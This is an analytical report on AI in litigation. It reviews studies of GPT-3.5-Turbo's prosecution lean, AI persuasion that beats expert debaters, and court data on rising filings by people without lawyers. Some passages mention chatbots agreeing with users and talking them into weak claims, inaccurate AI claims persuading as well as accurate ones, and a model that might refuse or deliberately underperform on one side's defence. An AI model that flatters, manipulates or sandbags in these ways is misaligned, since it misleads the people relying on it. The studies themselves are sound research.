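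When a defendant never responds, the assistant does part of the work of contesting the claim. It can detect mismatched dates in two documents without the defendant having to hire anyone or learn to use a chatbot, but it can't raise a defence that isn't in the file, such as that the defendant already paid or that the company sued the wrong person.

### Whether the same model helps both sides equally

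Products for prosecutors and defenders may rely on the same underlying models. Even with identical access, opponents could get unequal help if the model is biased towards the conclusions one of them wants. In *Hiding in Plain Sight*, Pulvino, Sutton and Naddeo (2026) looked for this bias in GPT-3.5-Turbo, an OpenAI model older and weaker than GPT-4.

The researchers started with 20 real police reports of arrests for shoplifting and drug offences, from Buffalo, Seattle and Oklahoma City. For each report they wrote a second version with a legal flaw, such as an unconstitutional search or evidence that the suspect was the wrong person. Eight flaws were minor, four moderate and eight severe. They also varied the suspect's name and stated race. The model wrote a memo on each case and scored how strongly it favoured filing charges. Some requests came from a prosecutor and others from a defence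 lawyer, and each had a short and a long version. The researchers submitted every report many times and collected more than 140,000 responses.

They found a lean towards prosecution in requests from both sides. The suspect's race made no significant difference, although they had expected racial bias. The table shows approximate average scores, calculated by adding up the estimates in their statistical model. A score above 50 favours filing charges.

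| Who asks, and how | Original report | Report with a severe flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Prosecutor, long request | 80 | 49 |
| Defence lawyer, long request | 74 | 39 |
| Prosecutor, short request | 88 | 60 |
| Defence lawyer, short request | 85 | 70 |

In responses to the long defence request, a minor or moderate flaw lowered the score by only four to six points. One memo for a defence lawyer acknowledged that the substance had not tested positive for cocaine but still predicted that the prosecution would probably go ahead. Another predicted shoplifting charges and ignored a statement in the police report that the suspects had paid for the items.

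The difference between long and short requests was often larger than the difference between prosecution and defence. When a report had a severe flaw, a defence lawyer's long request got an average score of 39, which indicates a weak case, while a short one got 70. The requests differed in more than length, so these scores don't establish that training gives people another advantage. The prosecutor's long version, for example, offered diversion (sending the suspect to a treatment or similar programme) as an alternative to charges, told the model to consider limited resources, and used a scale of 0 to 100 instead of 0 to 10. Any of these changes could have lowered the scores.

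A bigger problem with reading the scores as bias against the defence is that the defence requests asked mainly what the prosecutor was likely to do. If prosecutors usually file charges after an arrest, a high score may be an accurate forecast, which a defence lawyer would want. The researchers also compared the scores with one another rather than with human prosecutors' decisions on the same reports, so they can't show that 74 was too high for an ordinary case. Their comparison of flawed and unflawed versions is more convincing, because a drop of five points seems too small for a new fact that could defeat the charge, even without human decisions for comparison.

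Pulvino and colleagues suspect that the lean comes from the model's training text. Charging documents, police reports and press releases present the prosecution's side, and more than 90% of convictions result from guilty pleas. Cases that prosecutors quietly drop leave much less writing behind. This explanation is plausible and would apply to other models too, but developers also shape models in later training and have greatly improved their legal reasoning since GPT-3.5-Turbo. The scores in the table are therefore not a sound basis for judging a current product. A defender's office could repeat the test on any tool before buying it, by inserting known flaws into old case files and counting how many the tool finds.

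This kind of bias could hurt prosecutors as well as defendants. A prosecutor who trusts the memo may file a case that collapses once the defence challenges the search. A defendant could be harmed if their own lawyer trusts the memo and recommends a guilty plea before anyone challenges the search. The experiment did not measure either effect, because no lawyer acted on the memos.

### Persuading people who hear only one side

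An AI tool that finds the right argument must also help persuade someone. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of its four studies, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal before and after discussing it with a partner. The researchers did not tell them whether the partner was a person or an AI model.

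The human persuaders ranged from ordinary online workers to 56 elite debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the topics, had about eight hours of paid preparation and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still shifted opinion by 4.6 percentage points more than the debaters did. It beat the best performers from a persuasion tournament by 5.6 points, professional canvassers by 5.9 and ordinary online workers by 8.2.

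The debaters then spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. Coaching did not improve their results significantly, and a gap of 4.1 points remained. But the gap disappeared when the researchers made the AI write at human speed and length. Without this restriction, its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half.

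The restriction cut the number of checkable factual claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Groups of persuaders that made more claims changed more minds, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. People's sense that a partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were wrong. So a person facing an opponent with better AI may not be able to tell that anything unfair has happened.

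The fourth study also measured the effect on donations by letting participants give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a conversation on an unrelated subject, canvassers raised the average donation by about 7 pence and AI raised it by 21 pence. Neither effect was detectable when the researchers offered a new bonus four and a half months later. The changes in opinion had mostly faded too, though AI's effect was still 1.5 points larger than that of human persuaders after five to ten months.

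These results don't show that the side with better AI would persuade a judge. Participants heard only one side, whereas a judge reads the other party's reply, can ask for the source of a claim, and has to give reasons that an appeal court may examine. A judge also knows the subject. AI's advantage over human persuaders was 5.4 points among participants who knew more about the issue beforehand and 7.0 points among those who knew less. This difference suggests that expertise gives some protection, but the more knowledgeable participants were members of the public, not professional decision-makers.

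Courts also restrict how much each side can say, which seems to be what gives AI its advantage. Many limit the length of written arguments and the time for spoken ones, much as the researchers limited the AI in their second study. Under such limits, software can still help a lawyer choose the best 30 pages, but the lawyer can't win by filing 300. Jurors are ordinary people, like the participants, but they hear live witnesses and lawyers from both sides. Hackenburg and colleagues note that a persuader's standing and rapport with the listener may count for more in face-to-face settings such as courtrooms and negotiations.

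Settlement talks conducted by message are a much closer match. A company could use AI to write to a self-represented person, who might accept an offer before any judge reads the exchange. Whether the effect lasts matters less here, because a signed settlement remains binding after the person's opinion has changed back. The donation study comes nearest to testing this, but giving away part of a £1 bonus is far easier than giving up a legal claim.

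Even if both parties had equal access, the model's developer would have influence over both. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that a company could decide which positions its models will argue for. If a model refused to draft a particular defence, or drafted it less well than it could, an opponent using the same model would have an advantage even though both parties had paid the same price.

### From better documents to different verdicts

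The experiments on legal work measure grades, speed, accuracy or self-reported productivity. The effect on verdicts could be much smaller or larger than the effect on grades, and it probably varies by type of case. Many cases have a clear answer on the facts, so better writing changes nothing, but a small improvement might decide the result in a close case.

The students and lawyers in these trials also face no opponent who responds. In the worked example from contest theory, the richer side spent more once the poorer side got a better tool, which took away part of the poorer side's gain. A trial in which a student drafts a complaint alone can't show that response, or what happens when both sides submit longer and better arguments to a judge who has no extra time to read them.

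A mock court could test how unequal access to AI affects rulings. Researchers could give pairs of opposing lawyers the same case file and randomly assign AI to neither side, one side or both, then have judges decide without knowing who used it. Giving both sides AI but one side a stronger model would show how much a difference in model quality matters. Some pairs would need to match an experienced lawyer against a novice to show whether AI makes up for missing skill. The researchers should also record how long the judges take and how many false citations they miss.

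## Federal court records since chatbots became common

The experiments measured the quality of documents, while court records show how people use AI in real disputes. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 gave almost everyone in the United States a cheap drafting tool at about the same time, and the much stronger GPT-4 followed in March 2023. If wider access to these tools helps people who can't afford lawyers, federal court statistics should show more of them filing cases and perhaps more of them winning.

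Federal court records provide a much weaker test than a randomised trial. No group of litigants went without chatbots, so researchers can only compare the years before with the years after, when much else changed too. Lawyers also gained AI tools in the same period, so the records cannot show what would happen if only the weaker side got help.

### More people sue without a lawyer

Shah and Levy (2026), in *Access to Justice in the Age of AI*, studied more than 4.5 million federal civil cases filed since fiscal 2005, excluding prisoners' cases and mass lawsuits. Self-represented litigants accounted for about 11% of filings for almost two decades. Their share was still 11.4% in fiscal 2023, which ended that September, then rose to 14.5% in 2024 and 16.8% in 2025. The number of such cases rose from an average of 23,210 a year to 41,490.

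Almost all of the growth came from plaintiffs. Cases in which only the plaintiff lacked a lawyer nearly doubled, from 19,705 a year to 39,167, while cases in which only the defendant lacked one fell from 4,650 to 3,896. Since only plaintiffs choose to go to court, the growth seems to come from people deciding to sue. Filings by people with lawyers did not fall, which suggests that most of the new plaintiffs would otherwise have stayed out of court, though many people may also have dropped their lawyers and been replaced by other clients.

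Shah and Levy sorted 86 types of case by how often people had handled them without a lawyer before chatbots. They called the types with higher rates simple and those with lower rates complex. Simple cases include civil rights claims, foreclosures and employment discrimination, while complex cases include patents, product liability and insurance. The self-represented share rose sharply in simple cases and barely moved in complex ones. For about 63% of the simple cases, the federal courts publish a complaint form that a layperson can fill in. In about 30% of the complex cases, the plaintiff asks a judge to review another body's decision, such as a refusal of Social Security benefits, and so has to find a legal error in an existing record.

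Part of the difference in growth comes from the sorting itself. If self-representation rose by half in every type of case, a 50% share would rise to 75%, but a 4% share only to 6%.

Cohen-Sasson (2026), in *The New Pro Se*, found almost the same increase in about 2.8 million filings. Plaintiffs without lawyers brought 11.3% of cases before ChatGPT, 16.9% afterwards, and 22.3% in the last quarter of the 2025 fiscal year. Their share had been nearly flat before ChatGPT came out, then climbed by about three percentage points a year rather than jumping at once, as one would expect if people took up a new tool gradually. Both studies use the same court database, so their agreement is better evidence of the size of the increase than of its cause.

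### How cheaper drafting changes who files

Shah and Levy explain the pattern with a model of a person who can hire a lawyer, file alone or do nothing. Hiring a lawyer is worth the expected recovery minus the fee. Filing alone is worth a smaller expected recovery minus the person's own effort, and doing nothing is worth zero. AI makes filing alone more attractive because it reduces the effort and improves what the effort produces.

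Suppose a lawyer charges $8,000, and preparing a case alone takes $3,000 worth of effort, which a chatbot cuts to $1,000. One claimant expects to recover $7,000 with the lawyer or $2,000 alone. Without the chatbot, either option loses $1,000, so this person does not sue. With it, filing alone nets $1,000, so they sue. Another claimant expects to recover $10,000 with the lawyer or $4,000 alone. Without the chatbot, this person hires the lawyer and nets $2,000. With it, they file alone and net $3,000.

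Neither claimant has a better chance of winning than before. The first now has a lawsuit, and the second is $1,000 better off despite expecting to recover $6,000 less. In the model, filings can therefore surge without any improvement in results per case.

Let V be the value of a lawyer to a litigant, counting both the extra recovery and the effort saved. The litigant hires one if V is at least the price p. If AI lowers V by an amount a, everyone whose V was between p and p + a now does without a lawyer. The self-represented share rises by roughly a × f(p), where f(p) measures how many litigants were nearly indifferent between hiring a lawyer and going without. Many litigants in foreclosure cases were nearly indifferent and very few in patent cases were, so the model predicts more growth in foreclosures. But the formula covers only people who give up their lawyers, and the steady number of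 represented cases suggests that newcomers account for more of the increase.

The model also assumes that anyone can get a lawyer at some price, but some people have to choose between using AI and not suing. Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager at Google, approached about 80 lawyers and legal organisations after four universities rejected Zhong's son, and none would take on a discrimination suit. The two used AI to draft and file the complaints themselves, and have since partly defeated a motion to dismiss one case, according to Law360 Pulse's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success*.

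The clearest example of AI bringing in new plaintiffs comes from Vermont, where self-represented cases rose from about 45 a year to more than 1,100 in the 2024 fiscal year. Nearly all of the increase came from immigrants asking the court to order the federal immigration agency to decide pending applications. Online groups had recommended Vermont as a quick court and shared instructions. One widely read guide told applicants to have Microsoft's Copilot draft the petition and then pay a freelance lawyer $150 to check it, which costs much less than full representation. Shah and Levy found that leaving Vermont out changes the national share by less than half a percentage point, so these cases explain little of the national rise.

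### Hardship, politics and AI detectors

Shah and Levy write that they "do not claim to identify a causal effect" of GPT-4, although their conclusion calls the increase "technology-driven". Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* objects that they overlooked economic hardship. American household debt reached $18.8 trillion by the end of 2025, and more people were falling behind on car loans and credit cards. Creditors sue people who fall behind, and someone who can't pay a $2,000 credit card bill can't afford a lawyer.

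This explanation fits the records poorly, because people sued by their creditors are defendants, and the number of defendants without lawyers fell. Hardship could also produce plaintiffs, such as workers who sue after losing their jobs. But Cohen-Sasson found that the share of self-represented litigants who had the filing fee waived because they could not afford it fell from 42.3% to 35.9%. Combined with the filing counts, those percentages imply that people who paid the $405 fee account for roughly three quarters of the increase. Fee waivers are an imperfect measure of poverty, since some people can afford the $405 fee but not a lawyer.

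Georgetown Law also points to the last recession, when it says self-represented filings rose by 42% between 2008 and 2012. Law360 Pulse, using data from the federal courts' administrative office, puts the increase at nearly 13% between 2007 and 2013. Either way, hardship can probably raise filings without AI. Even a 42% increase is well short of the recent one, which took filings 79% above their long-run average.

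Georgetown Law also says that the rise in the self-represented share began in 2021, before ChatGPT. In the case-level data, which put the share somewhat higher than the filing statistics do, it rose from 12.5% in 2021 to 14.1% in 2022. But it had also been 14.1% in 2019, so the early rise only returned it to its pre-pandemic level. It then reached 17.1% in 2024 and 19.9% in 2025.

Weaker federal enforcement is a better explanation for part of the increase. By October 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that polices lenders, had dropped or scaled back 42 enforcement actions, and the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division had lost an estimated 70% of its lawyers. Georgetown Law argues that people then had to bring cases that the government would once have brought for them. These changes began in January 2025, so they could have contributed to the large rise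 in that fiscal year, but not to the rise of about three percentage points the year before, which is more than half of the total increase.

American politics also can't explain increases in other countries. Australia's Federal Court assigned 861 cases brought by self-represented people to judges in the 2025–26 fiscal year, up from 477 a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Australian Court Reports More Cases Involving Self-Represented Litigants* (2026). The court's figures do not show whether AI contributed to the increase, and a single year's change in one court could have many causes.

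Shah and Levy looked for AI-generated text in 1,600 federal complaints, 200 from each year from 2019 to 2026, using a commercial detector called Pangram. It flagged one of the 800 complaints filed before 2023. The flagged share rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 3.5% the following year and 10.5% the year after that, and it reached 18.0% among complaints from the first months of 2026. With 200 complaints a year, the margin of error on the 2026 figure runs from about 13% to 24%.

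Georgetown Law replies that detectors are unreliable. Other researchers have found that some wrongly flag writing by people who use English as a second language and miss AI text that someone has paraphrased. The study that Shah and Levy cite for Pangram's accuracy also did not use legal documents. The 800 older complaints reduce much of this concern because they are legal documents and produced only one false alarm. Missed AI text would make the 18% figure too low. The concern about second-language writers is harder to dismiss because the sample contains relatively few complaints by people without lawyers, and false alarms could be more common among them.

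The 1,600 documents include complaints that lawyers wrote, although Georgetown Law and Law360 Pulse both treat the whole sample as self-represented filings. The sample leans towards lawyers' complaints because it comes from a public archive whose contributors are mostly attorneys, journalists and researchers. It shows that AI text has become common in federal complaints, but not that the new plaintiffs produced it. These plaintiffs' use of AI could well be higher than 18%.

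Cohen-Sasson looked for signs of AI writing in 12,842 complaints by self-represented plaintiffs in civil rights cases and a broad group of other cases under federal statutes. A score combined three signs: sentences of similar length, words that chatbots overuse, and a varied vocabulary. Cohen-Sasson flagged a complaint if its average rank on the three was above the 75th percentile. Some human writing also passes that threshold, so the increase in the flagged share over the years before ChatGPT is more useful than the share itself. The increase was 13.9 percentage points among free-form complaints and 4.3 points among those on court forms, which leave less room for a chatbot's prose.

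The flagged share also rose in step with ChatGPT's user numbers, but so would anything else that grew steadily between 2023 and 2025. The proportion of documents with all three features rose from 2.1% to 8.3%, which is better evidence because features with a common source would be expected to appear together.

Cohen-Sasson counted about 6,400 cases a quarter from self-represented plaintiffs after ChatGPT's release, up from 4,150 before, so roughly 35% of the later cases are additional. Only 13.9% of the later cases show detectable AI drafting. Either most AI use leaves no visible trace, or something else also brought people to court. The first is plausible because people may use a chatbot for research or rewrite its text. Chatbots fit the timing and the type of litigant better than the rival explanations do, but nobody has measured how much of the rise they caused.

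Federal court records may also understate the change, because state courts hear more than 90% of American cases and usually have simpler rules. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) describes a Stanford study which found signs of AI writing in more than a third of this year's civil lawsuits outside debt collection in San Francisco and Santa Clara counties. General AI detectors struggle with legal vocabulary and standard phrases, so the Stanford researchers had to calibrate theirs for the task. Georgetown Law's caution about applying the same method to state courts was therefore reasonable.

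### Being able to file and being able to win

Shah and Levy found only small changes in how self-represented cases ended after chatbots became common. Results should have got worse if chatbots mainly attracted people with hopeless claims, or improved if chatbots made people much better litigants.

| Result within 180 days | Before chatbots | After |
|---|---|---|
| Judge dismissed the case | 60% | 63% |
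| Settlement | 20% | 23% |
| Self-represented party lost | 19% | 13% |
| Self-represented party won | under 1% | under 1% |

The 180-day limit accounts for the slow recent cases that have not finished. If half of all cases take six months and half take eighteen, someone who looks only at cases filed last year that have finished will see the quick ones and conclude that courts have sped up. Shah and Levy avoided this by including only cases that had at least 180 days to finish and counting the results of those that finished within that time. The limit makes the comparison fair, but it leaves out most cases that last long enough to reach a trial, so it probably understates how often self-represented people eventually win.

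Georgetown Law points out that losses fell by six percentage points and settlements rose by three, and argues that people who do better in court are hard to describe as a burden. But it leaves out a rise in dismissals that offsets half of the fall in losses. Dismissals and losses together fell from 79% to 76%, so the improvement is about three points. That improvement may be real, but the records do not show how much defendants paid, so a $500 settlement to end a nuisance suit looks the same as a $50,000 settlement for a serious injury.

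Percentages also don't show how many more people now get each result. Settlements within 180 days rose from about 390 a quarter to more than 900, and dismissals from about 1,200 to more than 2,500, or about five additional dismissals for every two additional settlements. Whether plaintiffs gained overall depends on what the settlements were worth and how much money, time and hope plaintiffs lost in the dismissed cases.

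Cohen-Sasson compared flagged and unflagged complaints filed after ChatGPT's release, using only those that people wrote freely. The flagged complaints looked more professional, with a median of 6.0 legal citations per thousand words against 4.4. Yet judges dismissed 61.1% of the flagged cases that had ended and 53.6% of the unflagged ones. Flagged cases were also more likely to end before the defendant answered (47.8% against 39.0%).

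Citations may help so little because federal judges look mainly at whether a complaint's facts make the claim plausible. A chatbot can supply statutes and precedents, but the plaintiff has to provide the facts, such as what a supervisor said and when. More citations can't make up for facts the plaintiff leaves out.

Flagged plaintiffs won three of their 47 cases that ended in a clear judgment for one side, or 6.4%, compared with 8.4% for other plaintiffs. Both rates exclude settlements and dismissals, which is why they are higher than Shah and Levy's. One more win for the flagged plaintiffs would have erased the difference, so the comparison provides almost no evidence about whether AI changes the chance of winning.

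The gap in dismissals is based on many more cases, but it doesn't show that using AI makes a judge more likely to dismiss a given claim, because the people who used AI may have had weaker claims to begin with. Writing a complaint used to take so much work that many people with doubtful cases gave up, and a lawyer might have warned others that they would lose. Cohen-Sasson argues that AI removes both filters. Chatbots also tend to agree with their users, so they may convince a person with a weak claim that it is strong.

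This gap could arise even if AI helped every user. Suppose AI reduced dismissals from 54% to 50% among people who would have sued anyway, but also brought in new plaintiffs with weak claims, 80% of which judges dismissed. If these newcomers made up 37% of the flagged group, the group's overall dismissal rate would be 61%, as Cohen-Sasson found. The example is hypothetical, but the flagged group probably does include some newcomers. About 79% of flagged complaints came from plaintiffs whose names had not appeared in the sample before, compared with 70% of unflagged ones.

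Timing may also have inflated the difference. AI writing became more common each year, so flagged cases are on average more recent, and the recent cases that have already ended are disproportionately ones that judges dismissed quickly. Cohen-Sasson acknowledges that many recent cases are still pending but, unlike Shah and Levy, did not give every case the same amount of time to finish. Errors in the flagging probably reduced the difference, because any unflagged plaintiffs who used AI and any flagged ones who did not would make the two groups more alike.

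A fairer test would give AI to a random half of people who had already decided to sue, so that both groups had claims of similar strength. Until someone runs one, the records are much stronger evidence about AI's effect on filing than about its effect on winning. More people can now bring a complaint before a federal judge, and the proportion who win has stayed very low.

Being able to file still has some value. Cohen-Sasson notes that people may care about a hearing even when they lose, and that if the success rate holds steady as filings increase, more cases succeed. In cases like those in Vermont, applicants get what they wanted as soon as the agency decides, even if no judge rules.

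But people who file without a lawyer can lose a good claim. James Tyminski, an Ohio lawyer who represents defendants, told Law360 Pulse about a plaintiff who filed five or six very long amended complaints, apparently with AI. The court struck most of them and then dismissed the case, though Tyminski thought the plaintiff would have recovered something with a lawyer.

### More work for the other side

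A docket is a running list of everything that happens in a court case, including motions, replies, orders and hearing dates. Shah and Levy matched 46 million docket entries to their cases in the 54 federal districts with complete data. In cases with a self-represented party, the number of entries per case in the first 180 days rose from 16.9 before chatbots to 23.3 in the second quarter of 2025. Because there were also more of these cases, the total number of entries per court rose by 158%. Economic hardship might bring more people to court, but it would not obviously increase the number of entries per case.

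Cases in which everyone had a lawyer also grew, from 18.2 entries to 22.5. Shah and Levy suggest that lawyers are using AI too, and they warn of an arms race like the one in the contest model. The figures fit that warning but don't establish it, because they come from two sets of cases rather than from the two sides of the same case, and because an entry may be a judge's order or a hearing date rather than a party's filing. To detect an arms race, researchers would have to count each party's filings and check whether one side's increase follows the other's.

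Defence lawyers say the extra filings cost their clients money. Kristin White, a partner at Fisher Phillips, which represents employers, estimates that a case against a self-represented plaintiff who uses AI costs 10% to 15% more to defend than a typical employment claim, because the plaintiff demands more to settle, files many motions and fights harder over discovery. Minh Vu of Seyfarth Shaw, who defends businesses in disability cases, described getting replies to filings "within an hour". Both spoke to Bloomberg Law for *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* (Strom, 2026). White's figure is an experienced lawyer's impression, not a measured average, and defence lawyers have more reason to notice and mention difficult opponents than easy ones.

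Fisher Phillips counted 49% more self-represented employment cases in 2025 than in 2024. Seyfarth Shaw found that federal housing discrimination suits filed without a lawyer rose by 69% in the first nine months of 2025.

Higher defence costs give the plaintiff bargaining power. In the earlier settlement example, a $100,000 claim had an even chance of success, a trial cost each side $10,000, and the two settled for $50,000. If AI raises the defendant's costs by 15% and cuts the plaintiff's to $2,000, the defendant will pay up to $61,500 and the plaintiff will refuse anything below $48,000. The midpoint rises to $54,750, although the claim is no stronger. The added bargaining power could explain some of the additional settlements, and it would help plaintiffs with bad claims as much as those with good ones.

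Courts can order a plaintiff to pay for wasted legal work, but the award may not cover all of it. In a dispute over internet addresses such as "a.com", the law firm Arnold & Porter asked for more than $210,000 for dealing with a self-represented plaintiff's invented citations and repeated motions. The judge awarded a little over $66,000. The plaintiff appealed with a 456-page opening brief, which included motions the judge had already criticised for false citations.

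Strom reports that at least 24 self-represented litigants in the United States have had to pay penalties for misusing AI since mid-2023. That is very few compared with the 41,490 cases that self-represented people filed in 2025 alone, and it includes only those whom a court caught. Damien Charlotin, who maintains the database of such rulings, says many of them were already abusing the courts in other ways.

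### Judges' time and their own use of AI

Only Congress can add federal judges with lifetime appointments, and it last comprehensively expanded the district courts in 1990. These judges can't turn cases away just because they are busy. They must also read self-represented filings generously and look past technical mistakes, so a long AI-written complaint may take more of their time than one of the same length from a lawyer. In *Judicial Economy in the Age of AI*, Arbel (2025) warns that making claims cheaper to bring could improve access to justice but also make courts worse at delivering justice.

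The delays one might expect had not appeared by the end of 2025. Shah and Levy found that about the same proportion of self-represented cases finished within 180 days as before the pandemic. Judges and their staff may have worked harder or given each filing less attention. The records can't show which, because they include the number of documents but not how carefully anyone read them. If attention did fall, people with good claims but poorly drafted filings would probably suffer most.

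Judges also face new demands besides AI lawsuits. The Denver Focal's *Colorado Federal Court Braces for 7,000 Civil Filings* (2026) reports that the chief magistrate judge of Colorado's federal court expected civil filings to double in 2026, partly because immigrants were challenging their detention. A delay in that court would therefore be weak evidence about the effect of chatbots.

Judges could use AI to keep up, but accounts differ on whether they are allowed to. Shah and Levy write that interim guidance from 2024 prohibits federal judges from drafting opinions with AI, which they give as a reason to think courts can't expand their capacity. The guidance appears much looser in a letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee from the Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025), which dates it to 31 July 2025 and says it aims to allow judges and staff to use and experiment with AI.

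According to the letter, the guidance cautions against handing core judicial functions, such as deciding cases, to AI. It also recommends extreme caution with new legal questions and tells users to check everything the software produces. The letter doesn't mention a ban on drafting with AI. FedScoop likewise reported that the guidance permits the use of AI.

The guidance has never been public, according to InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report, so the letter is the best available account of it. The judiciary sent the letter after two judges admitted that AI played a part in court documents containing errors. Both accounts could be right if the 2025 guidance replaced an earlier, stricter policy, but the letter does not mention one. On the available evidence, judges' use of AI depends more on their own choice than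 on a national prohibition.

For *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) surveyed a random sample of 502 federal judges in December 2025, and 112 replied. More than 60% of those who replied had used at least one AI tool in their work, though only 22.4% did so weekly or daily. The judges preferred products built into legal databases to general chatbots, and legal research was the most common use.

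According to Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools*, about 20% of the judges formally prohibited AI in their chambers, 17.6% discouraged it, a third permitted or encouraged it, and 24.1% had no official policy. A litigant's papers may therefore go to a judge whose staff can search them with AI or to one whose staff must read every page unaided. Actual use could be lower than reported, because nearly four in five of the sampled judges did not reply and those interested in AI may have been more willing to answer. Use could also have risen since the survey, as the tools have improved a great deal in a year.

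In the same survey, 45.5% of judges said their court administration had provided no AI training, and 15.7% were not sure. Cohen-Sasson points out that a plaintiff can start using a chatbot in minutes, while a court must first consider procurement, ethics and reliability. Litigants can therefore adopt each new model much faster than judges can.

Some courts already use AI for routine work. Last year, self-represented people brought 49% of appeals in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. These appeals were often handwritten, and the court uses AI to turn the handwriting into readable text. The Ninth Circuit and two other appeals courts use AI to check tens of thousands of filings against their technical rules. These uses save staff time and may help people with illegible handwriting, but judges still have to weigh the same arguments.

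Shah and Levy suggest sending more simple cases to magistrate judges, or creating a lower court that would sort the simplest ones mostly with AI. If that court's software wrongly marked a complaint as hopeless, a person with no lawyer would have to notice the error and persuade a human judge to review the complaint. National policy is moving slowly. The judge who leads the judiciary's AI task force said in September 2026 that further guidance might come within a year, and by November officials were close to shelving a separate effort to write court rules for AI, according to Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest*.

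## Debt collectors and health insurers against individuals

The growth in self-represented federal cases came almost entirely from people who chose to sue, whereas in a debt collection suit the company sues and the individual has to respond. Debt collectors bring thousands of nearly identical claims, while most of the people they sue have one case and no lawyer. Health insurers have a similar advantage when they refuse to pay for treatment, although few of those disputes reach a court. In both settings, individuals usually lose because they don't respond to the suit or appeal the denial, so AI that improves people's arguments helps only those who take that step.

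### How a debt suit ends without a contest

Many debt suits begin with an unpaid credit card or medical bill. A lender or hospital that can't collect may sell the debt, often for a small fraction of what is owed, to a debt buyer, a company that tries to collect it at a profit. To sue, the debt buyer files a complaint stating who owes what, and someone has to deliver a copy to the defendant. The defendant then has a fixed time to respond. In most Utah cases, defendants who receive the papers within the state have 21 days, according to KSL's *Debt collection lawsuits surging in Utah*.

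In many states, the defendant in a debt collection suit must file a formal written answer, sometimes with a fee of hundreds of dollars, before the court sets a hearing, according to The Journalist's Resource's review of research on these suits. If the defendant doesn't file an answer, the company asks the court for a default judgment.

With the judgment, the company can take part of the defendant's wages or bank balance, or put a lien on their property. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Surge to Pre-Pandemic Highs* reports that a judgment can last at least ten years in 35 states and Washington, D.C. In Massachusetts, the unpaid amount grows by 12% a year. A Michigan woman lost a quarter of her wages for more than eight weeks over a five-year-old utility bill she didn't know she owed.

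Debt collection suits usually end in default. In Massachusetts, 56% of consumer debt cases did so in 2025, according to GBH News' *Consumer debt collection cases spike 60% in two years in Mass. courts* (2026). Petersburg Pilot's *The number of debt collection cases in Alaska state courts is soaring* (2025) reports that in Oregon, only 4% of defendants responded to suits filed between 2017 and 2023, and courts entered default judgments in almost 70% of cases. Companies drop or settle many of the other cases, and judgments for defendants are very rare.

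Fewer than 4% of people sued for debt have a lawyer, according to Pew Charitable Trusts' *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts*. Pew's earlier report put the share below 10%, and as low as 0.6% in some data, so it varies from place to place.

### More suits from fewer companies

Nobody publishes a complete national count of debt suits, but Pew estimated that companies filed up to 4.7 million in 2022. The table combines local figures from KSL, GBH News and Petersburg Pilot with preliminary data from the National Center for State Courts' *Early data signals increased civil filings, decreased clearance rates in 2025*. The center, a nonprofit that compiles state court statistics, uses a "seller-plaintiff" category that consists largely of suits by creditors and debt collectors.

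| Where | Filings in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Massachusetts | 146,000 | up more than 60% since 2023 |
| Utah | 76,006 | up 23% since 2019 |
| Alaska, January to September | 3,447 | up 84% since 2022 |
| Twelve states and territories, seller-plaintiff cases | more than 234,000 | up about 170% since 2022 |

The increases since 2022 look larger partly because filings had fallen during the pandemic. Utah's increase is much smaller when measured from 2019, though filings there are still rising. Companies had already filed 80,501 suits in Utah by early November 2026, more than in all of 2025. Growth since 2019 has been much faster elsewhere. In St. Louis County, Missouri, the number of debt suits nearly doubled between 2019 and 2025.

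A few companies bring most of these cases. Nine filed more than three quarters of the Massachusetts suits. In four states with suitable data, the debt buyer LVNV Funding filed 23% of all debt suits in 2025. It filed nearly five times as many suits in those states that year as in 2019. In Indiana, the ten busiest plaintiffs' share rose from 28% in 2019 to 47% in 2024.

### Whether AI is driving the filings

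Contract cases, which include debt suits, rose by 21% in 2022 and 15% in 2023, while other kinds of civil case did not rise in the same way. In June 2025 the National Center for State Courts suggested that AI might explain part of the increase. Diane Robinson, a researcher at the center, said in Law360's *More AI-Generated Filings Could Be Coming To State Courts* that nothing in the economy explained the difference, which left generative AI as a possible cause, but that court administrators don't know for certain.

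The timing is a problem for this argument, because the larger of the two rises, 21% in 2022, came almost entirely before ChatGPT's release. The comparison with other cases is also weaker than it looks. Pandemic relief ended and more people fell behind on their credit cards, which would increase debt suits but not car accidents or property disputes.

Filings have also grown at different rates among companies that could all buy the same software. In Massachusetts, LVNV's filings rose by more than 170% between 2023 and 2025, while those of Midland, another large debt buyer, rose by more than 70%. That gap seems more likely to come from different decisions about which debts to buy and when to sue than from access to a language model.

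Debt collection firms probably use AI to draft complaints. Robinson told The Journalist's Resource that it would be surprising if they did not, and that AI makes filing in bulk easier and quicker. But a court can't tell who or what wrote a valid complaint, so it can't count the ones that AI drafted. *Artificial Intelligence in State Courts* (2025), the National Center for State Courts' slides for a conference that month, presented the cause of the increase as a question. The slides also included a concern, under the heading "Garbage In/Garnishment Out?", that defective complaints could turn into default judgments.

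David Freeman Engstrom, a Stanford law professor and co-author of the earlier analysis of Colossus, said in The New York Times' *It's Easier Than Ever for Debt Collectors to Take Consumers to Court* (2026) that technology has made it easier for debt buyers to purchase and analyse large batches of overdue accounts, and so to make money from smaller balances. This doesn't depend on language models, since software for sorting accounts and filling in templates is much older.

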